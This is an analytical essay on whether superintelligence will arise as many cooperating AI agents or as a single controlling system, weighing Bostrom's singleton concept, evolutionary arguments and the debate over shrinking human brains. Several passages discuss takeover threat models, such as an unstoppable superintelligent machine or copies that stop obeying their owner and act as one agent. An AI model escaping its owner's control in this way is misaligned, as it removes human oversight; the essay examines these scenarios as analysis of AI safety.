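# Does evolutionary history favour collective over singleton superintelligence?

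## What are collective and singleton superintelligence, and what is the evolutionary argument?

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans, including large human organisations, across nearly all domains. Most older writing about it describes one machine that improves itself until nothing can compete with it. Some researchers now expect superintelligence to come instead from many AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, taking actions and using tools. The agents would divide up work and share results, and together do what none of them could do alone. One argument for this view, drawn from human evolution, is that people became capable by living in groups and passing on what they had learned, and that AI will probably develop the same way.

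The answer matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers or humanity intend. If designers expect one overwhelmingly powerful system, they have one set of goals to get right and may not get a second try. If they expect many systems, they have more goals to worry about, but some of those systems might keep the others in check. Which situation arises depends on how many agents there are, how many different sets of goals they have, and who makes the final decisions. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from failing to separate these three factors.

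### Speed, collective and quality

The vocabulary comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that interact, and it improves when someone adds more of them or organises them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans do things that other animals cannot. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book, the collective form is especially good at tasks with parts that can be done at the same time.

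Groups of people already outthink individuals, so Bostrom counts a group as a collective superintelligence only if its overall performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any cognitive system that exists today. The group as a whole must perform at this level, but no single member has to. Large companies and scientific fields are collective intelligences, but they fall well short of this standard.

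The collective and speed forms of superintelligence are less distinct than they sound. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed finds it ten times sooner, while ten people searching side by side are only slightly faster than one, unless they find a clever way to complement each other. By this reasoning, a fast enough single mind can do whatever a comparable group can, without needing to communicate. Groups often combine different knowledge, but one fast mind could also try different approaches at different times. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, makes a related criticism of present systems, arguing that adding agents mostly increases speed and that the gains on harder problems run out quickly.

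Bostrom also distinguishes what each form can do directly from what it can do through the things it builds. Any of the three could eventually produce the other two, so their "indirect reach" is the same. This complicates forecasting, because a society of agents might come first and then design a single system better than itself. Those who predicted a collective would then be right about the first stage but wrong about the final outcome. In organism.earth's collection of quotes from Nick Bostrom, he raises a similar possibility for the internet, asking whether it could become more than the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" and come to house a "unified super-intellect".

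### Construction and control

A monolith is a superintelligence built as one system rather than as a group of agents. The term does not specify who, if anyone, the system answers to. "Singleton" is the term that describes control, and *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several powerful parties have different goals and none can overrule the rest.

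A singleton could be a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom writes that a singleton "need not be monolithic" and could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing their own aims, as a liberal democracy does. He thinks it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have tended to organise at ever larger scales.

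A few cases show how the number of agents, the number of sets of goals and the seat of final control can come apart.

| Arrangement | Agents | Sets of goals | Final control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system that no rival can stop | One | One | One party: singleton |
| Three rival monoliths of similar strength | Three | Three | Divided: multipolar |
| A million copies of one model, one owner, no serious rival | A million | One | One party: singleton |
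| Several rival companies, each with a million copies | Millions | Several, one per company | Divided: multipolar |
| A democratic world republic | Billions | Billions | One government: singleton |

The million copies under one owner are a collective by construction, since many agents share the work and perhaps no copy is superintelligent by itself. If the owner can defeat every challenger and set terms for everyone else, the arrangement is also a singleton by control. The forecast of many cooperating agents would then have come true in full, but one party would still run the world. If the owner instead had two competitors with fleets of similar strength, the outcome would be multipolar, even though the agents would work together in the same way.

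Copying also makes it easy to have many agents with few distinct goals. *Superintelligence 5* lists this among the advantages of digital minds, since their owners can duplicate them at will and the duplicates can have well-aligned goals because they are duplicates. If the million copies stopped obeying their owner but still agreed with one another, they could form a group agent, which is a group organised so that it has goals and makes decisions as a unit, as a company does. Bostrom goes further and counts a convergence of values alone as a possible singleton. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same goals, he would treat those goals and everyone who held them as one agency in a broad sense. Control can therefore become unified without an owner or a central office if nobody powerful disagrees.

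A smaller version of the one-owner fleet already exists. In September 2026, OpenAI put thousands of agents to work on a famous question about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow (Conover, 2026, *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). The company then announced a solution that it said took 10,000 agents 88 hours (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest problems*). OpenAI has strong competitors and is nowhere near being a singleton, but it directed all the agents in this project.

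### The argument, premise by premise

Advocates seldom set out the evolutionary argument as a list. Put that way, it has four premises:

1. Human capability grew through groups and not through better individual brains, which may even have shrunk.
2. Accumulated knowledge and population size drove the growth.
3. These causes belong to intelligence in general and not only to human biology.
4. They act on the development of AI.

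Therefore, advanced AI will be many cooperating agents.

The opening premise combines a claim about groups with a claim that human brains shrank. Researchers dispute whether recent human brains shrank at all, but the argument does not depend on shrinkage. If brains stayed the same size while people went from stone tools to satellites, something other than brain size must explain the change.

The premise looks too strong over a longer period. Human brains grew dramatically over a long time before any recent decline, and it would be odd if this growth had added nothing to human capability. Bostrom observes in his book that isolated hunter-gatherer bands don't belong to a giant collective intelligence, yet their skills suggest that humans owe much of their achievement to a better cognitive architecture than other animals have. An advocate can limit the argument to the more recent past, when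 technology advanced enormously with little brain growth. But then it only shows what groups can do once individual brains have stopped improving, and AI developers need not stop improving individual systems.

The knowledge in premise 2 is what anthropologists call cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and techniques that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Population size is relevant because more people have more ideas and a larger network loses fewer of them. Both are claims about the human past that archaeological and experimental evidence can support or undermine.

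Premise 3 is of another kind, and I suspect most of the argument's weight rests there.

Human groups may have mattered so much because individual humans are so limited. The skull limits the size of the brain, a life lasts a few decades, and whatever a person learns dies with them unless they pass it on. Digital minds escape several of these limits. In an essay on the website Edge, Bostrom points out that each new copy of an artificial intellect can start with all the knowledge its predecessors accumulated. If groups mattered because they made up for human limits, a machine without those limits might not need a group. The premise still holds if groups help for some deeper reason, such as the blind spots in any single point of view.

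Premise 4 could fail even if premise 3 is true, since companies build whatever works and pays. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four pathways from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches humans in every area) to superintelligence: scaling up models and data, technological paradigm shifts, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Developers can combine these, but only coordination requires many agents. The conclusion therefore holds only if coordination beats the other pathways or at least accompanies them.

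None of the four premises is about power. Having many agents disperses power only if the agents, or the parties who direct them, have different goals and none is strong enough to overrule the rest. Large cooperating groups have not always met these conditions in human history. Empires and armies also consisted of many cooperating people with a great deal of accumulated knowledge, and many of them had one ruler. Support for these conditions has to come from other evidence, such as who owns the computers and how far one developer can pull ahead.

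### Earlier "intelligence explosions"

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) give the fullest recent statement of the argument in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*. They describe the familiar picture of a single, titanic mind that bootstraps itself to godlike intelligence, and call it "almost certainly wrong" in its most fundamental assumption. They forecast that if AI follows the path of earlier major evolutionary transitions, in which separate units combined into larger ones, the next leap in intelligence will be plural, social and entangled with humans. That condition largely overlaps with premises 3 and 4.

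Evans and colleagues describe three earlier "intelligence explosions". In the first, primate intelligence rose with the size of the social group, not the difficulty of the habitat. Human language then let knowledge accumulate across generations without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. Later, writing, law and bureaucracy moved social intelligence into institutions that could coordinate over longer periods than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounts did for the economy. Evans and colleagues conclude that the system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe. They argue that in each case a new social unit of cognition emerged without any upgrade to individual "cognitive hardware".

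The primate example does not fit that last claim well. The essay takes it from the anthropologist Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis, which holds that life in larger groups favoured larger brains. Larger brains are an upgrade to individual hardware, even if social life caused them. Language and writing are better examples. The essay's case rests mostly on accumulated knowledge and social organisation. It makes little use of population size as a driver of invention, and no use of the idea that human brains recently shrank.

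Evans and colleagues extend the argument to AI by noting that developers train large language models on the written output of human social life. In their view, the models therefore contain social intelligence in externalised form. They also cite their own work on reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. They report that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produce something like an internal debate, in which distinct perspectives question and correct one another. By priming the models for multi-party conversation, they found that this structure helps cause the models' higher accuracy on hard tasks. Rewards for correct answers were enough to produce this behaviour, without any training to debate.

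This is the most interesting evidence in the essay, and it supports both sides. It suggests that disagreement helps any reasoner reason well. But the debate took place inside one model. If a single system can hold such a debate internally, developers can get some of the benefits of a group without building one, which makes a monolith look more feasible than before.

Evans and colleagues expect the plurality to spread well beyond single models. An agent with a hard problem can already start copies of itself, give them different subtasks and recombine the results. A copy that gets stuck could then start more copies. Eventually, they predict, eight billion humans will interact with hundreds of billions and then trillions of agents, and intelligence will grow "like a city". On this view, policies against a monolithic singularity would target a technology that may never exist. However, a fleet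 of copies under one owner would also fit their description of agents that fork and recombine, so policies against concentrated power would still be relevant.

They seem to recognise that having many agents does not guarantee a balance of power. They write that power must check power, and they want people to build conflict and oversight into the institutions that agents work in, an approach they call institutional alignment. That advice would be strange if having many agents were enough, so it is better to read them as forecasting many agents and recommending dispersed control.

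Two of the three, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, later wrote *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026) with James Manyika. In it they are a little more cautious about the form AI will take, writing that AGI "may" arrive through societies of agents whose joint capacities exceed those of any one model. They hold as firmly as before that the major evolutionary transitions, from multicellular life to human culture, have been highly social, and that the next one will be too.

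### Neighbouring views

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, makes a similar forecast for a different reason. He argues that extra computing power helps greatly with well-structured problems such as proving theorems, but much less with problems involving societies, markets or the weather, where reliable information is scarce. An AI that only rewrites its own code learns nothing new about the world. Someone has to collect data, and he thinks humans do that best together, with help from AI, robots and instruments. He therefore considers a networked "Global Brain" of people and machines more likely than a single AI that improves itself to godlike power. Even if he is right about the data, a single owner could still run many sensors and robots, so his argument is stronger against an isolated machine than against a singleton.

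Buckley's blog post *Will machines take over the world?* draws on a paper by DeSilva and colleagues, who argue that human brains shrank in roughly the past 3,000 years as people began to share out their thinking and store some of it in writing. Machines are now taking over more of that work, and Buckley expects the result to resemble biology's "ecosystems, not futuristic battlefields". Organisms do not need great intelligence to depend on one another, as the relationship between people and their gut bacteria shows. Machines would do the specialised, energy-hungry tasks, leaving people the flexible tinkering and maintenance.

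That division of labour already looks dated now that agents solve famous problems in mathematics. An ecosystem is also a less comforting model than it sounds, because it can include parasites, which Buckley lists among the examples. Buckley also worries that human intelligence could become a "nice to have", and traits like that tend to fare badly in evolution. Buckley accepts the basic point about the shrinkage but finds parts of the paper odd, particularly the curve DeSilva and colleagues fitted to their data.

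## Did human brains shrink because societies began to think together?

The curve that Buckley found odd comes from an attempt to date the shrinkage. Anthropologists have reported since the 1930s that people today have smaller brains than people in the last ice age. They mostly judge this by cranial capacity, the volume inside the skull in cubic centimetres (cc), because brains decay. In *When and Why Did Human Brains Decrease in Size?*, DeSilva, Traniello and colleagues (2021) accepted these reports, tried to work out when the shrinkage began, and proposed shared thinking as the cause. If they are right about the cause, the evolutionary argument gains direct evidence that groups took over work from individual brains.

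### A bend in the line

DeSilva and colleagues analysed brain size over time with changepoint analysis, a form of regression that fits a line with bends in it instead of a single straight line. The software tests different dates for the bends and keeps those that bring the line closest to the data. It also gives the slope of each stretch, which the researchers read as a rate of evolution. Their dataset held 985 skulls covering about 10 million years, from extinct apes to recent humans. They took the logarithm of each skull's capacity so that a 10% change counts equally in a small brain and a large one.

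The main model excludes four skulls from two small-brained species, *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis*. Across the other 981 skulls, the trend in brain size changes three times. Brains began to grow quickly about 2.1 million years ago, grew more slowly from about 1.5 million years ago, and began to shrink about 3,000 years ago (95% confidence interval: 5,000 to 1,000 years ago). Including the four skulls makes the two older dates hard to tell apart but doesn't change the most recent one.

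After the last bend, the slope is −17.16 log10 units of brain size per million years. Over 3,000 years, that is a drop of about 0.051 log10 units (17.16 × 0.003), which multiplies brain size by 10^−0.051, or about 0.89. Brain size therefore falls by an estimated 11% or so. This estimate is imprecise because the slope has a standard error of 6.69, and moving the slope by that much either way gives a fall of anywhere from 7% to 15%.

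DeSilva and colleagues point out that the recent shrinkage is fifty times faster than the earlier growth. The comparison makes the recent change look unusually fast because it sets 3,000 years against stretches of half a million years or more, which average out the ups and downs within them. At 25 years to a generation, brain size fell by less than a hundredth of a standard deviation per generation, which selection could easily produce. The fitted line accounts for 79% of the variation in the data, but nearly all of that must come from the long rise from ape-sized brains to human ones, so a model could fit that rise very well and still be wrong about the last few thousand years.

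### The same skulls without a fall

Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, reanalysed the same data and found no fall in brain size. (The Holocene is the geological epoch that began about 11,700 years ago.) Their first objection was that the skulls are unevenly spread over time. Of the 987 they counted, 578 came from the last 100 years. Only 23 came from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, when the change should have been under way, and from places as far apart as Algeria, England, Mali, China and Kenya. Of the 578 recent skulls, 307 belonged to the Morton Collection in Philadelphia, and it is unknown how many of those people had lived in farming societies. Another 165 came from Australian hunter-gatherers, who had never gone through the transition to complex societies that supposedly shrank brains.

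If the large recent collections in a sample like this happen to contain smallish skulls, a regression will show a drop in brain size shortly before the present, whatever happened in between. Villmoare and Grabowski noted that the recent skulls average 1,297 cc, while other published averages for modern people range from about 1,340 to 1,460 cc.

To correct the imbalance, Villmoare and Grabowski kept only *Homo sapiens*, whose fossils go back about 300,000 years, and averaged the skulls within each 100-year interval so that every interval had equal weight. They repeated the analysis on the last 30,000 years, where the data are denser. Neither series had a significant changepoint near 3,000 years ago (p = 0.739 and p = 0.259). They also applied the Davies test, which checks whether a bend improves the fit by more than chance would, to the original, unaveraged skull data. Once the model included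 the two ancient bends, no further bend was significant (p = 0.621). DeSilva and colleagues had not reported this test. Villmoare and Grabowski concluded that human brain size has been "remarkably stable" for 300,000 years.

DeSilva, Fannin and colleagues (2023) replied in *Human brains have shrunk*, objecting mainly to the averaging. With 100-year slices, one odd skull from a thinly sampled period counts as much as hundreds from a well-sampled one, and the 578 recent skulls become a single point. They would have preferred to weight or resample the skulls. The objection is fair, since the last 3,000 years span at most thirty slices, and far fewer contained skulls. A test that weak could miss a real fall, so Villmoare and Grabowski had no good reason to infer "stable" from "no significant changepoint". But the objection does not apply to the Davies test on the unaveraged skulls, and DeSilva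 and colleagues do not address that result.

They instead made a simpler comparison. In a revised dataset, 136 *Homo sapiens* skulls from the Pleistocene average 1,458 cc, while recent people average about 1,304 cc, which is 154 cc (10.6%) less. The difference between Pleistocene and Holocene skulls is statistically significant (t-test, p < 0.0001). They found no trend within the Pleistocene.

The size of the fall depends heavily on the modern average. DeSilva and colleagues checked the sources that Villmoare and Grabowski had cited for a higher figure and found averages between 1,308 and 1,392 cc, with a weighted mean of 1,345. Using 1,345 instead of 1,304 reduces the fall to about 8%. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives a similar contrast from another compilation, with averages of 1,499 cc for 29 skulls from the Upper Palaeolithic,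 the last part of the Old Stone Age, and 1,330 cc for more than 500 modern ones. The paper reports a reduction of 12.7%, but this is the gap as a share of the modern figure, and as a share of the older figure it is 11.3%.

*Human brains have shrunk* also reviews a long record of earlier work. In 1984 Beals and colleagues compiled 5,288 cranial capacities from 122 populations and regarded a decline over the past 100,000 years as confirmed. In 1988 Maciej Henneberg examined nearly 13,000 skulls, mostly using linear measurements, and found a decrease of 10–17% since the Mesolithic, the period just before farming. By 2004 he had more than 14,000 and put the loss at 100–150 ml, most of it in the last 3,000 years. *Climate Change Influences Brain Size in Humans* (Stibel, 2023) used 298 specimens from the past 50,000 years and also found smaller brains in the Holocene. These studies overlap somewhat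 in data and researchers (Stibel is a co-author of the reply), and many of the skulls come from Europe. Still, it is unlikely that they all err in the same direction.

### What each side gave up, and the trouble with the date

In 2023, DeSilva and colleagues conceded that their sample leaned heavily towards recent people, which could have made the estimated date too recent or hidden an earlier changepoint. They also accepted that brains had probably shrunk at different rates in different regions. They dropped the Morton skulls, which Samuel Morton's followers had used to promote white supremacy, and reported that the modern average hardly changed. They removed four juvenile Neanderthals and a duplicate, and added 13 skulls from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, a period for which they had few.

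Villmoare and Grabowski conceded less. Their reanalysis reproduced the two ancient bends, and they acknowledged that their 300,000-year series remained badly skewed even after averaging. In Live Science's *If humans are getting smarter, why are our brains shrinking?*, Villmoare still says he sees no evidence of meaningful change since human brains took their modern form.

A fall in human brain size of roughly a tenth since the ice age looks more likely than not. The main weakness in the evidence is the older sample, which has only 136 skulls spread over almost 290,000 years, and nobody can know how well the surviving skulls represent the people who lived then. The evidence that the fall began about 3,000 years ago is much weaker. DeSilva and colleagues found a large difference between skulls from before and after that date, but any fall between the ice age and the present would produce a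 difference, whenever it began.

Other researchers' dates for the shrinkage vary widely. Kara-Yakoubian's report on Stibel's climate study, *New research links climate change to shrinking brain size in modern humans* (2023), puts the start at roughly 15,000 years ago. *One Health, Two Species*, a review of domestication and ageing in dogs and humans, reports a reduction of 10–15% over the past 30,000 years.

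| Researchers | When brains shrank |
|---|---|
| Beals and colleagues | Over the last 100,000 years |
| Ruff and colleagues | From about 35,000 years ago |
| *One Health, Two Species* | Over the last 30,000 years |
| Stibel | From about 15,000 years ago |
| Henneberg | During the Holocene, mostly in the last 3,000 years |
| DeSilva and colleagues | From about 3,000 years ago |
| Villmoare and Grabowski | No detectable fall |

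The spread in estimated dates matters because DeSilva and colleagues reject most rival explanations on the grounds that the proposed causes happened at the wrong time. If brains began to shrink 15,000 years ago rather than 3,000, several of those explanations become plausible again.

### Shared knowledge as the cause

The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, so selection will keep it large only while the benefits of the extra size outweigh the energy it uses. DeSilva and colleagues suggest that those benefits fell once people could rely on what others knew. Groups can make better decisions than their members, specialists can each master a part of what the society needs, and from about 5,000 years ago writing could store some of the rest. The world's population also rose from around five million when farming began to more than 100 million by 3,000 years ago. A person with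 a slightly smaller brain would then have lost little and saved energy. The explanation needs both effects, because weaker selection for large brains would not shrink them without selection to save energy.

DeSilva and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is indirect, since changepoints can date a trend but not identify its cause. Their theory is also awkward. They argue that living in larger groups helped brains grow in the Pleistocene because people had to keep track of one another, but they also use larger groups to explain why brains later shrank. Both could be true if writing, specialisation or sheer numbers reversed the effect at some point, but the theory could have explained brain growth in the Holocene just as easily.

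To see how social life affects brains, DeSilva and colleagues look to ants, which offer more than 14,000 species to compare. In fungus-growing ants whose workers all have the same build, bigger colonies go with smaller brains. These ants are farmers, which invites comparison with human history, but other ants show the opposite pattern. One study they cite compared weaver ants with a garden ant of the same body size. Weaver ants have the more complex society, with large colonies, different castes of worker and nests that they build together. They also have larger mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain that handle learning and memory, and the tissue in them appears to use less energy. Another study found that workers in species with larger colonies have larger brains overall. In mole rats, the mammals with the most ant-like societies, there is no clear relationship. We therefore can't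 infer from a society becoming more complex whether its members' brains grew or shrank.

Ant workers mostly leave no offspring, so selection can favour smaller worker brains if the colony benefits. People in large societies still have their own children, as DeSilva and colleagues acknowledge, and they still compete with their neighbours. A slightly cleverer farmer might do better than the one next door, even if the village shared a great deal of knowledge.

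The other support comes from a computer simulation, *Shrunken Social Brains?* (Reséndiz-Benhumea, Sangati and colleagues, 2021). According to DeSilva and colleagues, it demonstrated that small-brained agents that interact can match the behavioural performance of larger-brained agents acting alone. But the agents were simulated robots with two or three neurons and no task to perform. Some evolved alone with nothing to sense, and others evolved in pairs that could hear each other. The researchers selected them for the entropy of their neural activity, which is roughly how varied it was.

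Paired agents with two neurons scored about as high on this measure as solitary agents with three (p = 0.79 for the difference, with ten runs of each). Reséndiz-Benhumea and colleagues therefore showed that having a partner can make up for a missing neuron. But the third neuron was still useful to paired agents, raising their entropy by about as much as it did for solitary ones. Smaller brains would have an advantage only if there were a penalty for each extra neuron, and this model didn't include one.

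The timing also fits the theory poorly. Writing existed 3,000 years ago, but very few people could read. Villmoare and Grabowski argue that because farming and complex societies arose at different times in different places, brains should have shrunk at different times too. A good test would follow several regions separately and see whether skulls shrank earlier where cities arose earlier, but the dataset is far too thin for that. Brains also seem to have shrunk in groups where the theory wouldn't predict it. DeSilva and colleagues cite evidence of shrinkage among hunter-gatherers who never took up farming. They answer that hunter-gatherers have complex social networks as well. That may be true, but hunter-gatherers had such networks long before 3,000 years ago.

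Stibel agrees that culture took over some of the brain's work, but he dates the change quite differently. *Evolution may have capped human brain size to balance energy costs* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes Stibel's analysis of 800 skulls, in which brain size peaked about 100,000 years ago. He links the end of growth to "cognitive offloading", the shifting of mental effort into tools, language and shared culture. If the same cause could have started either 100,000 or 3,000 years ago, its rough fit with any one date is weak evidence for it.

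### Other reasons for brains to shrink

Smaller bodies usually come with smaller brains, and people did get smaller. Henneberg told Live Science that men averaged about 1.75 metres at the end of the ice age and 1.65 metres in farming communities by the middle of the Holocene. But the anthropologist John Hawks has estimated that losing about 5 kg of body weight would shrink the brain by only 22 ml, less than a fifth of the actual reduction. DeSilva and colleagues added in 2021 that bodies started shrinking about 50,000 years ago, long before brains did. In their 2023 reply, they instead cite a Holocene reduction in body size as making a reduction in brain size more believable. Both statements can be true if bodies kept shrinking into the Holocene, but then the timing doesn't rule out body size as part of the cause.

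Climate fits the timing better if the decline began at the end of the ice age. Stibel found that brains were smaller on average in warm periods than in cool ones over the past 50,000 years, and he favours the explanation that large brains give off heat and are a burden in a warm climate. Humidity and rainfall predicted brain size less well, according to the description of his dataset, *Global climate change and Homo brain size*. But the warm period in question is the Holocene, and nearly everything else changed then too, including food, settlement and the number of people, so the effect of climate is hard to isolate. Evidence from a longer period gives this explanation less support. In *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, Will and colleagues looked at the past million years and found that colder regions consistently had larger-bodied humans. But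 Will told Archaeology, for *Scientists Investigate Climate’s Impact on Human Evolution*, that the environment has influenced body size much more than brain size.

Diet and disease are plausible causes, because people's health got worse as farming spread. Farming began about 10,000 years ago, which roughly fits Henneberg's date but is too early for DeSilva's. DeSilva and colleagues acknowledge that fighting off more infections may have taken energy from the brain. But nutrition deserves more attention than they give it, because it can change brain size without any evolution. Hawks told Live Science that brains in industrialising countries have grown larger again over the last 150 years, probably mostly because of better food and the larger bodies that came with it. If brain size can recover in about six generations, some of the earlier loss may also have come from how people lived rather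 than from their genes, which would leave less for any theory about selection to explain.

Another explanation is self-domestication, the hypothesis that human groups bred aggression out of themselves by killing or excluding their most violent members. Domesticated mammals tend to have smaller brains than their wild relatives, so smaller human brains would be a side effect of tamer temperaments. DeSilva and colleagues reject this because its advocates place the process about 300,000 or 80,000 years ago, far too early to explain a fall in brain size in the last 3,000 years. *One Health, Two Species* links self-domestication to shrinkage over 30,000 years, especially in the limbic system, which is involved in fear and aggression. Skulls are poor evidence for shrinkage in a particular region because, as Tattersall and colleagues note, nobody can closely determine the relative volumes of different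 brain regions from a fossil skull.

Work on dogs makes the objection about timing look weaker. In *Brain size reduction in dogs was already established*, Cucchi, Hays and colleagues (2026) compared 22 prehistoric wolves and dogs with 185 modern ones. Supposed early dogs from the Pleistocene, including one from 35,000 years ago, had brains no smaller than those of the wolves around them. By 5,000 years ago dogs' brains were 46% smaller, about the size of those of small terriers and toy breeds today. Genetic and fossil evidence suggests that people domesticated dogs more than 20,000 years ago. If the early animals really were dogs, their brains may have stayed large for thousands of years after domestication, and a delay in humans would be less strange. It is also unclear how much domestication contributed to the shrinkage. Garamszegi and Kolm (2024), in *The reduction in relative brain size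 in the domesticated dog*, found no clear sign that the dog's small brain is exceptional within the dog family.

Pigs were long the textbook case of domestication shrinking the brain, with reported reductions of 30–40%. Cucchi, Neaux and colleagues (2024), in *How domestication, feralization and experience-dependent plasticity affect brain size variation*, measured 92 adult skulls and found a reduction of 18%, which was not significant when they compared wild boar with individual breeds. They expected that if taming worked mainly by reducing male aggression, the effect would show in differences between the sexes, but adult males and females had brains of similar size in both wild and domestic animals. They regard this as a refutation, which seems too strong because brain scans of their growing boars did show a difference between the sexes. Two other results are more informative. Wild boar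 that grew up in captivity had slightly larger brains than hunted ones, though the difference could be due to chance, and Australian feral pigs still had small brains after up to two centuries in the wild. Brains therefore do not reliably shrink in captivity or recover in the wild.

Tattersall and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to a change in how individuals thought. They propose that people began to think in symbols about 100,000 years ago, probably when they invented language, and that this way of thinking produced better results with less brain tissue, which made large brains wasteful. But the large skulls in their comparison come from the Upper Palaeolithic, tens of thousands of years after the supposed change, so this theory needs a long delay too. The theory would also reverse the evolutionary argument, because brains would have shrunk as a result of individuals thinking better.

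Several of these causes may have acted together, but none has strong evidence. The case for shared thinking rests largely on a match with a date that its proponents are now less sure of.

### Brain size and ability

A smaller brain is not necessarily less capable. DeSilva told Live Science that brain size is only weakly related to measures of intelligence among living people. Einstein's brain would have fitted a skull of about 1,291 cc, slightly below the modern average in DeSilva's data. A brain's folding, wiring and internal proportions may matter more than its volume, and skulls preserve little evidence of them. For this reason, some researchers interpret the Holocene decline in brain size as a gain in efficiency. Even if we were certain that brains shrank by 11%, that would not establish that individuals became less intelligent, or that they stayed the same while groups improved.

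A recent study of much older skulls raises the related question of whether selection for intelligence drove brain growth to begin with. In *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo*, Hubbe and Harvati (2026) analysed 87 skulls from across the human genus, 63 of them fossils and 24 from recent people. The university's announcement, *Larger Brain, Smaller Face* (2026), instead describes all 87 as fossils. Hubbe and Harvati arranged the skulls in sequence from early *Homo* to recent humans, with a separate line for Neanderthals, and compared six models of how a trait changes over time. The models included a steady push in one direction, a random walk, and stasis, in which a trait stays around one value. Each model's share of the support depended on how well it fitted the data, with a penalty for complexity.

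The random walk model best fit the main change in the shape of the human braincase, with a weight of 0.96 out of 1, compared with 0.04 for steady selection. For overall braincase size, stasis had a weight of 0.84. These results are evidence against the assumption that brains grew because each generation's cleverest people had the most children.

Hubbe and Harvati report that braincases became smaller in later and recent *Homo sapiens*, but they put all Holocene people into one group. Their method cannot date a change within the Holocene, so their finding has little to do with the dispute over the last 3,000 years. They also measured the outside of the skull. Each sequence had only a handful of steps, which they warn may be too few to detect bursts of selection separated by long pauses. Other evidence points towards selection. *Accelerated evolution increased craniofacial divergence between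 humans and great apes* compared humans with other living apes and found about twice as much change on the human branch as a neutral model with a constant rate would predict.

Hubbe and Harvati suggest that brains grew when something loosened the limits on their size, and that culture may have done this, for example through cooking and better access to meat. If so, shared knowledge and individual brains would have grown together. DeSilva and colleagues propose that culture instead reduced brain size in the Holocene. The two accounts are compatible, but if both are right, there is no general rule that stronger groups mean smaller individual minds.

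### The first premise with and without the shrinkage

If brains did shrink by about a tenth and the cause is never found, that would still give some support to the premise that human capability grew through groups. Farming, cities and science arrived while average brain volume was falling or had already fallen, so larger brains cannot have produced them. But the shrinkage would not show that groups made individual brainpower dispensable, because worse food or a warmer climate could have caused it. Advocates also could not rule out that brains improved internally as they got smaller.

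If Villmoare and Grabowski are right that human brains did not shrink, the premise is hardly weaker, since it never depended on shrinkage. People had brains of about the present size for most of the 300,000 years before anyone farmed or wrote. Shared knowledge could therefore explain these later developments, though the timing doesn't prove that it does.

The shrinkage would be meaningful evidence for collective superintelligence only if researchers could tie it to shared thinking, for instance by finding that brains shrank earlier in the regions where large societies formed earlier. Even then, it would show that people could manage with a smaller brain that used less energy when they had others to rely on, not that a group of smaller minds can do more than an equally well-connected group of larger ones.

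## How does cumulative culture make groups more capable than their members?

People have long used techniques that none of them could have worked out alone. One is the preparation of bitter manioc, a starchy root that contains cyanide, which people make edible by leaching it thoroughly and toasting it. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, which takes the example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, even small amounts of cyanide do serious harm in the long run, and people cannot taste them. A cook who cut the leaching short might reasonably conclude that the extra work was pointless, and any illness would come much too late for her to realise her mistake. Someone experimenting alone could easily settle on a poisonous recipe, while people who follow tradition without knowing the reason for it stay healthy.

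### The cultural ratchet

Knowledge like this can build up only if people copy it accurately. Suppose a technique has ten steps and a learner gets each step right 95% of the time. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.95^10, or about 60%, and the chance that the technique survives five learners in a row is about 8%. With 99% accuracy per step, the chance of surviving five learners rises to about 60%. Teaching and language help people copy accurately. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews experiments in which people passed paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets down a chain of learners, and reports that improvements were more likely to accumulate when people could teach or talk.

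Accurate copying only preserves what people already know, so improvements come from experiments and sometimes from lucky mistakes. Most changes probably make a technique worse, but learners tend to copy whoever gets the best results, so good changes spread and bad ones mostly die out. Researchers compare this to a ratchet, which turns forwards but does not slip back.

Learners can also combine techniques from different people. A hunter who learns about arrows from one neighbour and poisons from another can make poisoned arrows, even if neither neighbour had thought of it. The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of techniques: ten techniques can form 45 pairs, and twenty can form 190. Most of those pairs are useless, but people can pick out the few that work by copying selectively.

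No one person has to remember all of this. *The origins of human cumulative culture* describes a "network memory" among hunter-gatherers, in which different people specialise in different parts of what the group knows. Objects store knowledge too. Someone who finds a discarded basket can often work out how to make another, although *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture* notes that this is much harder when the finished object doesn't show how it was made. Writing later preserved knowledge that no living person remembered. Henrich and the psychologist Michael Muthukrishna call a population that learns and innovates in this way a collective brain.

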